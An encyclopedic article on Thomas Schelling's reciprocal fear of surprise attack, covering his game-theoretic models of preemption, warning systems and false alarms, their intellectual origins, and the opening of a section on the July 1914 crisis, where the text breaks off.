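# The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack and Preemptive War

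## How two sides that want peace can come to attack each other

In a reciprocal fear of surprise attack, each of two sides has a reason to strike because it expects the other to strike, though both prefer peace. The name comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about the idea for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked closely with the US Air Force. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players who understood their situation could still be led to attack by what they expected of each other. Historians have since used the idea to explain the outbreak of the First World War, and strategists have used it to decide which nuclear weapons to build and where to put them. It now also comes up in arguments about AI.

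Most people meet this problem through the story that opens the chapter on surprise attack in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has a gun. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But whoever shoots first will probably live, and the householder cannot be sure that the burglar knows he means no harm. A burglar who expects to be shot has a reason to fire in self-defence. That gives the householder a reason to shoot, even though he does not want to and does not think the burglar wants to either. The burglar can reason the same way about the householder, and the chain of suspicion can go on (he thinks I think he thinks I will shoot) without either man wanting a fight.

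Schelling saw the same structure in business partners who each suspect the other may run off with the firm's money, and in gang members who inform on each other for fear that the others will silence them. It is harder than the story suggests to tell whether the long chain of suspicion adds to the danger when both people calculate calmly. Schelling's answer, from his formal model of the two armed players, is unexpected.

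### What the fear needs

The first condition is a first-strike advantage, measured by how much better a side does by attacking first than by being attacked first. If the two men stood behind bulletproof glass, neither would have this advantage, and each could wait to see what the other did. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) made the point about nuclear powers: a country that loses nothing by striking an hour later than its enemy can spend the hour finding out whether a war has started. In Schelling's view, wars are caused by decisions rather than accidents, and an accident leads to a disastrous decision mainly when the people in charge think they have no time.

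There must also be some doubt about the other side, though not necessarily about what it wants. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2024), a handbook chapter on the economics of conflict, distinguishes uncertainty about an opponent's aims, about what the opponent has done, and about what the opponent has seen of one's own actions. The householder could be certain that the burglar is peaceable and still worry about how the burglar interprets the gun in the householder's hand.

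Finally, the two sides must lack a reliable way to reassure each other. Talk alone is weak evidence, because a burglar who means to shoot will also say that he is leaving. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, point out that every kind of player, including the aggressor, wants the opponent to hold back and so has a motive to sound peaceful. They also find that talk can still work when the gain from striking first is small. Formal agreements have a different problem, because a government would most like to inspect how long the other will wait to be sure before it fires, and that is a future decision that can't be inspected. Physical arrangements can do better. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, recalled that ancient despots who hated one another exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass, neither of which required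 trust.

The first of these conditions matters most. If a surprise attack would gain nothing, two governments can distrust each other for decades without feeling any pressure to attack.

The fear concerns preemptive attacks, which a side launches because it believes that the enemy is about to attack. For example, an air force learns that enemy bombers are fuelling for a raid tonight and bombs them on the runway this afternoon. A side launches a preventive attack when no enemy attack is imminent but it expects the balance of power to worsen later. Thucydides, whom Baliga and Sjöström quote, has envoys from Corinth urge Sparta to fight Athens now rather than wait until the Athenians' "strength is greater". In another paper, Baliga and Sjöström call the danger of preemptive attack the Hobbesian trap and the danger of preventive attack the Thucydides trap.

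The difference matters because different evidence would stop each kind of attacker. Proof that the other side's bombers are fuelling for an exercise removes the reason for a preemptive strike, but it would not stop a government bent on preventive war, which never believed an attack was imminent. Real decisions mix the two motives. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck likened preventive war to suicide from fear of death, yet he also held that no government that thought war inevitable would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose when it began.

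### Stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists represent such a situation as a table of payoffs. In the table below, which uses Schelling's numbers, two sides, A and B, each choose to wait or to attack. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Both sides rank peace first, striking an unprepared enemy second, a war in which both attack third, and being caught unprepared last. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in Rousseau that the political scientist Robert Jervis retells in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A group of hunters can trap a stag and eat well if all of them stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a poorer meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who suspects that his neighbour will leave does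 better to leave as well. The neighbour might, for example, misunderstand the plan, be unable to resist a rabbit, or himself distrust a third hunter.

In the table, A waits if it is confident that B will wait, because waiting is then worth 1 and attacking 0.5. If A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B will attack, waiting is worth 0.1 on average and attacking 0.2, so A attacks even though it still prefers peace. At 40 percent, A would wait. A's choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do, and if both sides hold the same expectation, it can be self-fulfilling.

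Now suppose that a successful surprise attack pays much more, 1.5 instead of 0.5, and that the victim's loss grows to match.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −1.5, 1.5 |
| **A attacks** | 1.5, −1.5 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from two prisoners under separate questioning, each of whom gains by accusing the other no matter what the other does. A does better by attacking whether B attacks (0 rather than −1.5) or waits (1.5 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both attack and get 0, although each would have gotten 1 if both had waited.

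How war can be prevented depends on which of the two tables describes the crisis. In the stag hunt, fear is the only motive for war, so anything that credibly removes the fear, such as a telephone line between the capitals or observers at the airfields, prevents war. In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance does not help, because a side that is certain its enemy will not attack gets its best outcome by attacking. The players need either an enforceable agreement or a change in the payoffs. Jervis notes that repetition can also make cooperation possible, since a player who expects to meet the same opponent repeatedly has something to lose by cheating. Repetition is unlikely to help when cheating means an all-out attack, because, as Schelling pointed out, nobody can sue for damages afterward.

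Governments do not always know which game they are in. Jervis found a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan that reads almost like a payoff table. It compared what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It left out the peaceful case, in which neither built, so building was bound to look best. Schelling showed that enough doubt about the other side's self-control also gives the first table the form of the second.

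### Attack, defence and the safety of waiting

Jervis's own subject was a slower process, the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on his windows without threatening his neighbours, but the navy that Britain needed to protect its shipping before 1914 could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies, whatever the British intended. The security dilemma builds up over years, through fleets, alliances and buffer zones. The reciprocal fear of surprise attack arises in the hours or days of a crisis, but both sides enter that crisis with the forces they built up because of the security dilemma.

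How badly states suffer from the dilemma depends largely on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to take or destroy what another side holds compared with protecting it. Jervis divided this into two questions. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of offence, which mostly affects arms races. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other's blow, and here Jervis cited Schelling's reciprocal fear directly. A frightened state can dig in without threatening anyone when the defence has the advantage, but almost anything it does brings war closer when the offence has it. Beliefs about the balance matter as much as the balance itself, and in 1914 most European decision-makers wrongly believed that the offence had the advantage.

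Jervis emphasized how much a country stands to lose if it trusts the other side and is betrayed. A country that can survive a surprise attack can let the other side move first and respond afterwards, so it need not react to every ambiguous sign.

The offense-defense balance is hard to measure, as Jervis conceded, and the same equipment can serve either offense or defense. Schelling's example was the reconnaissance satellite, which can warn a defender or pick out targets for an attacker. A narrower idea, crisis stability, is often more useful for judging a crisis. It is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. Ordinary deterrence does not guarantee this. A threat of retaliation makes starting a war look worse than peace, but in a bad enough crisis a government may stop comparing war with peace and instead compare a war it starts with a war the enemy starts.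 It may then attack to avoid something worse. Schelling concluded that deterrence has to make a first strike unattractive even in that comparison.

The standard remedy is a second-strike force, meaning weapons that can survive an enemy's first strike and retaliate. If both sides have one, neither can disarm the other by surprise, and neither has to fire early to save its weapons. Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted in the Isegoria blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it can win* (2026), summarizes the resulting policy as "When in doubt, wait."

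### Warning systems and hair triggers

A side whose weapons would not survive a surprise attack has to rely on warning, which can fail in two ways. The warning system can raise a false alarm, or it can fail to identify a real attack in time. *The Strategy of Conflict* gives the example of a radar operator who mistakes a seagull for a bomber, or a bomber for a seagull. Better equipment can reduce both errors, but with the equipment a country already has, reducing one increases the other. An officer who requires less evidence before launching will miss fewer attacks but respond to more false alarms.

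Schelling also noted in a footnote that a missed attack can occur only when somebody attacks, while a false alarm can occur on any day of peace. The risk of a false alarm therefore adds up over time. If the chance of a false alarm were only one in ten thousand each day, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 30 percent.

A hair trigger is a readiness to respond with force quickly, on little evidence or with little human review. An enemy who knows that the defender can launch within fifteen minutes of a warning has little hope of catching the missiles on the ground, so a surprise attack is less tempting. But fifteen minutes leave hardly any time to discover that the warning was wrong, so an attack by mistake becomes more likely. That risk can also weaken the deterrent, because an enemy who thinks that the defender might fire in error has a new reason to fire first.

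A military system can react quickly without making accidental war more likely. Some critics said that keeping part of the American bomber force in the air at all times would lead to more accidents. Schelling replied that it could still make accidental war less likely, because a government with bombers safely in the air has less need to act on a doubtful radar picture. The danger also depends on what the system does when it reacts. *Arms and Influence* describes anti-missile defences that are always ready and fire only at hostile objects overhead. Such a defence may waste an interceptor or shoot down the wrong aircraft by mistake, but a retaliatory force that makes the same mistake starts a war.

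The theory alone does not show whether a faster defender makes a first strike more or less likely. That depends on how much a side gains by striking first, how often the alarms are wrong, and whether the defender could have waited safely. The cases that follow range from July 1914 to the AI systems that now help states and companies detect and respond to attacks. They bear on how often this fear has brought on a war that neither side wanted, and whether defenders that react at machine speed would bring one on more often.

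## Schelling's model of the two armed players

The householder and the burglar each feel a small temptation to shoot first, too small by itself to make either man fire. The temptation seems bound to grow as each considers what the other is thinking. Schelling wanted to know whether this "multiplier" effect would appear between players who calculate correctly.

Schelling wrote the paper in London between February and April 1958, on leave from the economics department at Yale. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, describes the news at the time. The US Strategic Air Command had put up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert. After several accidents with damaged planes and stray bombs, the British Parliament was arguing about the American aircraft on British soil. In April the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained about a press report that American bombers had set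 off on retaliatory missions because of meteorites and birds on radar. He asked his audience to imagine a Soviet bomber fleet happening to take off at the same moment. The two fleets would sight each other over the Arctic, and each would conclude that the other side had attacked.

Schelling's first attempt at a formula failed because it required a separate guess for every level of suspicion. He let P₁ be the probability that the burglar wants to shoot, P₂ the probability that the burglar thinks the householder wants to shoot, P₃ the probability that the burglar thinks the householder thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and so on. The chance of an attack is then 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)… The first four terms don't determine the fifth, so the series goes on for as long as a player keeps guessing. Schelling needed a model in which a few fixed numbers would determine all the higher levels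 of suspicion.

### When both players know the risks

Let peace be worth 1 to each side, and let a war in which both attack be worth 0. A side that attacks an unprepared enemy gets h, and its victim gets −h. In the stag hunt described earlier, h was 0.5.

Schelling then gave each side a probability, p, that it will attack even though it has decided to wait. The player might be irrational or secretly prefer war, or somebody might send the bombers by mistake. Both players know both probabilities, and each knows that the other knows them. These probabilities give the players some doubt to start from. Because both know exactly how large this doubt is, any further fear must come from their reasoning about each other, which Schelling wanted to isolate.

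Suppose that p is 0.2 for each side and that both decide to wait. Both actually wait 64 percent of the time, which is worth 1. Only A attacks 16 percent of the time, which gives A 0.5, and only B attacks another 16 percent of the time, which gives A −0.5. In the remaining 4 percent of cases both attack and get 0. The average for A is 0.64. If A decides to attack instead, it catches B waiting 80 percent of the time, and its average is 0.4.

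| | B decides to wait | B decides to attack |
|---|---|---|
| **A decides to wait** | 0.64, 0.64 | −0.4, 0.4 |
| **A decides to attack** | 0.4, −0.4 | 0, 0 |

The risk has made peace less valuable, but waiting together is still the best outcome for both, so both wait.

The general rule takes two lines. A's own p has no bearing on A's choice, because when A is going to attack by mistake its decision makes no difference. So consider only the cases in which A does what it has decided to do. If B has decided to wait, waiting is worth (1 − p₂) − p₂h to A, and attacking is worth (1 − p₂)h. The terms in p₂h cancel, and waiting is better whenever

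p₂ < 1 − h.

With h at 0.5, A can tolerate up to a 50 percent chance that B will attack without cause. That limit would rise to 90 percent if a successful surprise attack were worth only 0.1, and fall to 10 percent if it were worth 0.9, almost as much as peace.

When p is 0.8 for both sides, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both attack. If B's p is 0.8 but A's stays at 0.2, B still prefers to wait as long as A does too (0.46 against 0.40). But A, the steadier player, prefers to attack even if B waits (0.10 against −0.14). B can work this out, so B attacks as well.

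Schelling had hoped to show each player's fear increasing the other's, but the model does not produce this. If both values of p are below the limit, each player knows that the other has no reason to attack out of fear, so suspicions about the other's suspicions have no basis and the chance of attack stays at 0.2. If either value is above the limit, both sides attack with certainty. Thinking about the other's thinking never raises the chance from, say, 0.2 to 0.3. The smaller of the two probabilities doesn't affect whether fear leads them to attack. If A's p stays at 0.2 while B's rises from zero, the value of the game falls gradually to 0.25 for A and 0.55 for B, then drops to 0 for both when B's p reaches one half.

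Schelling gave up on the prisoner's dilemma halfway through the paper because it did not produce the spiral of reciprocal fear. Most retellings leave this out. According to Wilson, several scholars, including Robert Jervis, summarize the paper simply as a study of that game.

Schelling tried letting the players move in turn, with each round standing for one more cycle of "he thinks I think". The risks add up over the remaining rounds. For instance, a 20 percent chance on each of four turns comes to 59 percent, which is over the limit when h is 0.5. But again, either the total is high enough that whoever has the first turn attacks at once, or nobody ever chooses to attack.

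This result depends on two assumptions. The first, which gets less attention but is probably more important, is that two players who can both see that peace is best for both will choose it. Schelling used this assumption to rule out mutual attack, which is also consistent with good reasoning, because in the table above, if A is sure that B will attack, A gets 0 by attacking and −0.4 by waiting. He admitted that the assumption is doubtful when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack, because one player may then attack just to be safe. The game therefore shows only that fear adds no danger once rational enemies have confidence in each other's good sense, which they may lack in a crisis. The second assumption is that both sides know the risks exactly, and economists later dropped it in models with private information.

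Even so, the result is useful. Anyone who says a crisis will spiral into war because each side fears the other's fear should be able to name something besides mutual suspicion that keeps the fear going. Schelling found two such causes, nerves and faulty warning systems.

### Nerves and committees

Suppose the householder shoots out of nervousness, without calculating. The more likely he thinks the burglar is to shoot, the more frightened he gets, and the more likely he is to pull the trigger without meaning to. The burglar sees this and becomes more frightened himself, so in this case the fear does multiply.

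Schelling said only that a pair of simultaneous equations would describe this. As an illustration, suppose each man's chance of shooting is 5 percent plus a fraction of the other man's chance. If the fraction is 0.5, both chances settle at 10 percent. If it is 0.8, they settle at 25 percent. At 0.95, both men are certain to shoot, even though the starting chance is still only 5 percent.

A little unreliability can also have the opposite effect. The burglar's ammunition may be wet, or he may have forgotten to load his gun. If both men know there is some chance of this, each has less to fear and less reason to shoot.

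Schelling was not satisfied with this version, which he called physiological rather than intellectual, because neither man in it decides anything. Bad news may change a rational person's mind, but it doesn't make him somewhat more likely to do what he has decided against.

A committee, however, can behave in this way even if every member is calm and logical. Suppose a cabinet will vote on whether to attack, and its members differ in how much danger they will tolerate before they vote yes. If the danger rises a little, a few more members favour attack, but whether they form a majority depends on who attends that day. The probability that the cabinet votes to attack therefore rises gradually with the probability that the enemy will attack, and the enemy's cabinet works in the same way. Schelling gave this idea only one paragraph, but it deserves more because governments decide on war through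 groups far more often than through one person weighing payoffs.

### A warning system that can be wrong

Schelling also wanted the spiral to appear between single, calculating players, and he used the warning system to produce it. No general decides to be three percent more likely to start a war, but a general can have the same effect by letting the bombers take off on slightly weaker evidence.

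Let r be the reliability of a side's warning system, meaning the probability that it identifies a real attack in time to prevent surprise. Let b be the probability that the system raises a false alarm and the side attacks because of it. Catching more real attacks means accepting more false alarms, so b = f(r), where f is a rising function. A side may also attack without cause and without any alarm, with probability a. The total probability that a side attacks when it should have waited is p = a + b − ab, where subtracting ab avoids counting the same attack twice.

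If the victim's warning system works, both sides fight on equal terms and get 0. An attack on side 2 therefore brings side 1 only h(1 − r₂) on average. The whole situation is worth this much to side 1:

V₁ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + p₁(1 − p₂)h(1 − r₂) − p₂(1 − p₁)h(1 − r₁)

The first term is peace, the second is side 1 attacking by mistake and winning, and the third is side 2 attacking by mistake and winning.

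How sensitive should side 1 make its system? A slight increase in r₁ helps only if side 2 attacks and side 1 has not already attacked because of a false alarm. The gain per unit is p₂h(1 − b₁). The increase also brings f′(r₁) more false alarms per unit, where f′ is the slope of f. Each of these turns a decision to wait into an attack. If side 2 would have kept the peace, side 1 throws away 1 and gets a chance at h in exchange. If side 2 was about to attack anyway, the mistake spares side 1 a possible surprise. Side 1 should keep raising the sensitivity until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens when

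f′(r₁) = p₂h(1 − b₁) / [(1 − p₂)(1 − h(1 − r₂)) − p₂h(1 − r₁)].

Side 1's tendency to attack without cause, a₁, does not appear in the formula, because if side 1 is going to attack for no reason, the quality of its radar makes no difference.

The spiral starts when p₂, the probability that side 2 attacks, rises. The numerator of the fraction grows and the denominator shrinks, so side 1 accepts more false alarms. That makes side 1 more dangerous to side 2, which then accepts more false alarms too. As p₂ nears the level at which side 1 would attack deliberately, the denominator approaches zero and the best setting climbs steeply. All of this happens even though both sides are calm and calculate correctly.

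Schelling also noticed an opposing effect that later discussions tend to skip. The formula includes the other side's reliability, r₂, and a higher r₂ makes side 1 less trigger-happy. If side 1 attacks by mistake, it at least wins when the enemy is caught by surprise, but it gets a war on equal terms when the enemy sees the attack coming. False alarms therefore do more harm to side 1 when side 2 is more reliable, which gives side 1 reason to demand better evidence. In the worked example below, if r₂ rose from 0.27 to 0.5 and side 2's total chance of attacking stayed the same, side 1 would cut its false-alarm probability from 0.037 to 0.026. But side 2 usually becomes more reliable by accepting more false alarms, so the two opposing effects tend to occur together, and the net result depends on the shape of f.

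Schelling asked how strongly each side reacts to the other, because this determines whether the spiral stops. Suppose side 1's false-alarm probability, b₁, rises by s₁ for each unit rise in b₂, and b₂ rises by s₂ for each unit rise in b₁. If a disturbance raises b₁ by one unit, b₂ rises by s₂, b₁ rises by a further s₁s₂, and so on. If the product s₁s₂ is less than 1, the two sides settle down with b₁ up by a total of 1/(1 − s₁s₂) units. That total is a third larger than the original disturbance when both slopes, s₁ and s₂, are 0.5, and more than five times as large when both are 0.9. If the product is 1 or more, the adjustments never die out by themselves.

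A system can be stable, in that it returns to the same point after a disturbance, and still be dangerous. Wilson solved the equations for a detector with b = 0.4 + 0.3r, setting h at 0.4 and a at zero, and found that the two sides come to rest at a stable point. Wilson chose these numbers arbitrarily to illustrate the method. If you work out where that point is, each side has about a 68 percent chance of attacking by mistake, and there is only about one chance in ten that neither does.

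### A better detector can make both sides less safe

Schelling remarked in a parenthesis that better warning technology is not always stabilizing. The following calculation uses his formula to show how that can happen, but the numbers and the choice of f are not his.

Let h be 0.5 and a be 0.2 for both sides, and let b = cr². Here c is the false-alarm probability of a detector set to catch every attack, so a lower c means a better detector. Both sides have the same equipment, and each chooses the best setting against the other. Because the sides are alike, the chances of winning and losing by surprise cancel out, and the situation is worth (1 − p)² to each.

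| Detector | Reliability, r | False alarms, b | Total chance of attack, p | Value to each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.640 |
| c = 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.037 | 0.230 | 0.594 |
| c = 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.055 | 0.244 | 0.571 |
| c = 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.264 | 0.542 |
| c = 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.216 | 0.615 |

When c falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the better detector would halve false alarms, from 0.037 to about 0.018, if both sides kept the same reliability. But extra sensitivity now adds fewer false alarms, so each side chooses more of it, and they end up with more false alarms than before. This continues until c reaches about 0.083, where the best setting is to catch every attack and b is at its highest. Below that, sensitivity can't increase any further, so every improvement in the detector goes into reducing false alarms. Both sides are better off than they were at c = 0.5 only once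 c falls below 0.037, which requires a detector more than thirteen times better.

Better warning can therefore be either stabilizing or destabilizing. In this example, a moderate improvement hurts both sides and a very large one helps them. A strategist would have to know where a new technology falls on this path and what its owners will do with the improvement.

The spiral of fear turns out to have little to do with it. The reaction slopes in the example are only about 0.13 for the crude detector and 0.15 for the one with c = 0.25, so a disturbance grows by about 2 percent and then stops. The harm comes from something simpler. When a side makes its system more sensitive, it gets the protection, and the other side bears much of the cost in mistaken attacks. With the crude detector, fixed at a reliability of 0.27, the choice of whether to have one at all looks like this:

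| | B has no detector | B has a detector |
|---|---|---|
| **A has no detector** | 0.640, 0.640 | 0.581, 0.652 |
| **A has a detector** | 0.652, 0.581 | 0.594, 0.594 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gains a little by switching the detector on, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if neither had. The temptation to attack was too weak to create this dilemma, which arises instead from the players' choice of radar settings. Schelling compared them to two manufacturers who ignore the damage they do to each other. Protection against surprise harms the other player, while protection against false alarms helps him, so players who consider only themselves will produce too much of the first and too little of the second.

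The table should not be taken as advice to have no warning at all, although Schelling did draw that conclusion for two identical players who could enforce a bargain. In the model, the winner of a surprise attack gains exactly what the victim loses, so preventing a surprise does not benefit the two sides together. If the victim instead loses 1 while the attacker still gains only 0.5, having no detector is worth 0.56 to each side, and having a very good one, with c = 0.02, is worth 0.61. Schelling also held the parameter *a* constant. In reality, a government considering a deliberate attack may give up the idea when it learns that its enemy would see it coming, which is the usual argument for building warning systems. Wilson notes that abolishing them was completely at odds with what the other strategists at RAND believed.

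Some of the model's simplifications exaggerate the danger. In the model, every false alarm that gets past the filter starts a war, and a side that receives a warning cannot wait and retaliate later. Other simplifications understate the danger. For convenience, Schelling assumed that an attack set off by a false alarm is as likely to achieve surprise as a planned one. In a real crisis the enemy is probably on alert too, so the mistaken attacker would more often end up in a war on equal terms.

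### Where the model came from

The word "multiplier" comes from economics, where in the 1940s it referred to the way an extra dollar of investment could raise national income by more than a dollar, as each recipient spent part of what they received. Wilson argues that Schelling borrowed more than the word from economics. He had trained as a macroeconomist in the tradition of John Maynard Keynes, and his early articles are full of pairs of "behaviour equations", each showing how one quantity adjusts to another. He tested them by drawing two curves and seeing which one crossed the other from below. The 1958 paper uses the same test in nearly the same language, but without the graph. In 1946 Schelling had described an economy with no finite multiplier as "explosive", and in 1958 he used the same word for a pair of warning systems.

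The warning model takes one assumption from the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot's theory of two firms competing in a market. Each side reacts to the other's current setting as if it will never change, though it changes all the time. Wilson points out that Schelling's undergraduate teacher William Fellner had criticized this assumption severely. Fellner argued that the firms would keep finding out that they were wrong about each other and would eventually stop behaving as the theory says, an objection that applies to air forces as well.

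Schelling never saw the connection with Keynes. He did not mention it in print or recognize it when Wilson asked him about it shortly before his death. The case for a connection therefore rests on the resemblance between the equations and on what we know of his education. For the test of stability, the resemblance is very close and hard to believe a coincidence. Wilson is less convincing in separating the model from game theory. Schelling observed that the two sides would arrive at the same settings if each had to choose once, without seeing the other's choice. This is because the process of adjustment comes to rest where each side's setting is the best reply to the other's, which is how game theorists define an equilibrium. Wilson finds the observation puzzling and supposes that the players would first have to imagine the whole process of adjustment, but they would not need to. Schelling's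 Keynesian training gave him a way to ask whether the two sides would return to that equilibrium after a shock.

Field (2014) places Schelling even further from game theory in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*. The mathematician John von Neumann thought the United States should attack the Soviet Union at once, and in Field's view this was the correct conclusion for anyone who took the theory seriously. Field argues that if the players are selfish and have some chance of destroying the enemy's forces or its will to retaliate, the nuclear standoff is a prisoner's dilemma played only once, and attack is the only rational choice. Both superpowers held back for four decades, so Field concludes that deterrence depends on people not being entirely rational or entirely selfish.

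Schelling's arithmetic shows an error in this argument, or at least an assumption behind it. The chance of a successful first strike creates a prisoner's dilemma only if the strike is also worth more than peace (h greater than 1) or the risk of an attack without cause exceeds 1 − h. With h at 0.5 and p at 0.2, two perfectly selfish players who trust each other's reasoning will leave each other alone. Von Neumann may have believed that destroying Soviet power was worth more than living with it, but that is a political judgment that game theory cannot settle.

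Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, reports that historians disagree about whether Schelling or one of his colleagues, Bernard Brodie or Albert Wohlstetter, first thought of stability as a goal for nuclear forces. He adds that Schelling spoke in 2013 of how much he owed to Wohlstetter's essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. The dates that Wilson found in the archives favour Schelling for the concept. Schelling's paper circulated at RAND in the spring of 1958. The word "stability" appeared in Wohlstetter's lecture notes in May, and Wohlstetter finished the essay at the end of the year. But Schelling's debt to Wohlstetter is just as real. The 1958 paper doesn't distinguish weapons that can survive an attack from weapons that can't, and Schelling began to write about that distinction only after he arrived at RAND in late summer.

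Gavin raises the more basic objection that attacks without warning or any connection to a political quarrel are extremely rare, and that the strategists of the 1950s paid too much attention to the properties of weapons and too little to what governments wanted. Schelling's model represents everything that governments want by h and a, and takes both as given. It can therefore be used to work out how radar settings affect a hostile relationship, but not how hostile the relationship is, which may matter more.

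### What the two sides can do about it

The obvious remedy, an agreement by both sides to require more evidence before they act, is hard to verify because an inspector can count the radars and still not know how many blips it will take to launch the bombers. The complete absence of a warning system might be visible, but two countries can do without one only if a surprise attack is worth less than peace. If h is 1.5, each side's system has to catch more than a third of attacks to bring the average gain from trying below 1, the value of peace, and a system that does so will also produce some false alarms. A proper bargain would also take account of each side's tendency to attack without cause, and no government likes to admit that its own is above zero.

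For these reasons Schelling turned to things that both sides can see. The oddest of his conclusions is that a country may gain by giving up its ability to surprise the enemy. Suppose that h is 0.5, and that A's chance of attacking without cause is 20 percent while B's is 60 percent. A gets 0.20 by attacking and 0.12 by waiting, so A attacks, B foresees it and attacks too, and both end up with 0. Now suppose that A's forces are too slow and conspicuous ever to catch B off guard. A would get 0 by attacking and 0.08 by waiting, so A waits. B knows this, and there is no war unless one side starts it without cause. A is better off, even though it was the more peaceful side and would have used surprise only in self-defence.

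Paying for the other side's alert system can make sense for the same reason. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on the vault where they store their money. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, since otherwise they can't do business. A rich country might likewise help a poor adversary build better radar, so that the adversary feels less exposed and makes fewer mistakes. Schelling also sought to remove the reward for striking first when he advised, in the book's next chapter, on how many missiles a treaty should allow.

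The detector calculation suggests some caution about giving the other side better radar. If the new radar is only moderately better and its owner can choose the setting, it could produce more false alarms. The donor would do better to give equipment that reduces false alarms without making it easier to detect more, or to wait until it has something very good to offer. Reducing one's own capacity for surprise has no such drawback in the model. It lowers the reward for attacking and gives the other side less reason to keep its warning system so sensitive.

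The problem becomes harder when more than two players are involved. Schelling imagined two armed watchmen who patrol the same building at night, each inclined to shoot on sight. When one meets a man in the dark, it may be a burglar or the other watchman. Both watchmen would be safer if they could make a binding agreement to wait a little longer before shooting. But waiting also exposes them to burglars, and the more burglars there are, the more dangerous it is to wait.

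The threshold from the simple game applies to the watchmen if p is the chance that the man in the dark is a burglar who will shoot. With h at 0.5, a watchman should hold his fire as long as p is below one half. If a series of break-ins raises p from 40 to 60 percent, the watchmen will shoot each other if they meet, although neither thinks any worse of his colleague than before. Similarly, two countries that have learned to live with each other may return to quick reactions because of a threat from elsewhere, and each will still be exposed to attack by the other.

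Schelling credited Arthur Lee Burns, of the Australian National University, with the idea that a mischievous third party could carry out an attack of uncertain origin so that the two main enemies would blame each other. Burns had also considered warning systems that would let one side see what was on the other's radar screen, so that a government could check whether its adversary was seeing bombers or seagulls.

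## Europe in 1914: offensive plans, early mobilisation and closing windows

Schelling's model takes as given how much a side would gain from a surprise attack and how much each side prefers peace. Historians disagree about both for July 1914, which makes the crisis a difficult test of the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, although strategists have cited it for decades. In *The Cult of the Offensive*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera (1984) complained that American strategists had long assumed the First World War was preemptive without explaining how.

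Europe's great powers were divided into two camps. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy belonged to the Triple Alliance. The Entente consisted of France and Russia, which were allies, and Britain, which had a looser understanding with them.

| Date in 1914 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 June | A Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, kills Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. |
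| 5 July | Germany promises Austria-Hungary its full support. |
| 23 July, 6 p.m. | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia an ultimatum with a limit of 48 hours. |
| 25–26 July | Austria-Hungary rejects Serbia's reply. Russia begins preliminary military measures in secret. |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. |
| 29 July | Russia orders partial mobilisation, against Austria-Hungary only. |
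| 30 July, 6 p.m. | Russia orders general mobilisation, against Germany as well. |
| 31 July | Germany demands that Russia stop and that France say whether it will stay neutral. |
| 1 August | Germany and France order full mobilisation. Germany declares war on Russia. |
| 2 August | German troops occupy Luxembourg. Germany demands passage through Belgium. |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France. |
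| 4 August | German troops enter Belgium and make for the fortress of Liège. Britain declares war on Germany. |

Austria-Hungary seems to have acted deliberately, not in panic, during the first three and a half weeks of the crisis. In 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*, the historian Annika Mombauer writes that its ministers agreed on 7 July, over the Hungarian prime minister's objections, to provoke a war by making demands Serbia would have to refuse. They waited because many of their soldiers were on harvest leave and the French president was about to visit Russia, where he and the tsar could have planned a joint answer. The ultimatum reached Belgrade only when he was leaving for home by sea. The Austrian envoy had orders to break off relations whatever the Serbs said. Serbia accepted almost every demand, and even the German emperor, Wilhelm II, thought no reason for war remained, but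 Austria-Hungary declared war three days after Serbia's reply.

The German government had encouraged this from the start. Its promise of 5 July applied even if the war spread to Russia. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg thought Germany might gain from the crisis even without a war, because the Entente could break up if Russia backed down. He first tried to restrain Austria-Hungary on 29 and 30 July, according to LibreTexts' *July Crisis*. By then it was clear that Britain would probably fight, and the Russian army had begun to mobilise.

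### Why a day seemed to matter

A European army in peacetime had only a fraction of the men it would need in a war. To mobilise, a government called up its reservists, who collected their weapons and travelled to the frontier on thousands of timetabled trains. This could multiply an army's strength within two weeks. An army that started a few days before its enemy might therefore be able to attack while half the enemy's men were still on trains.

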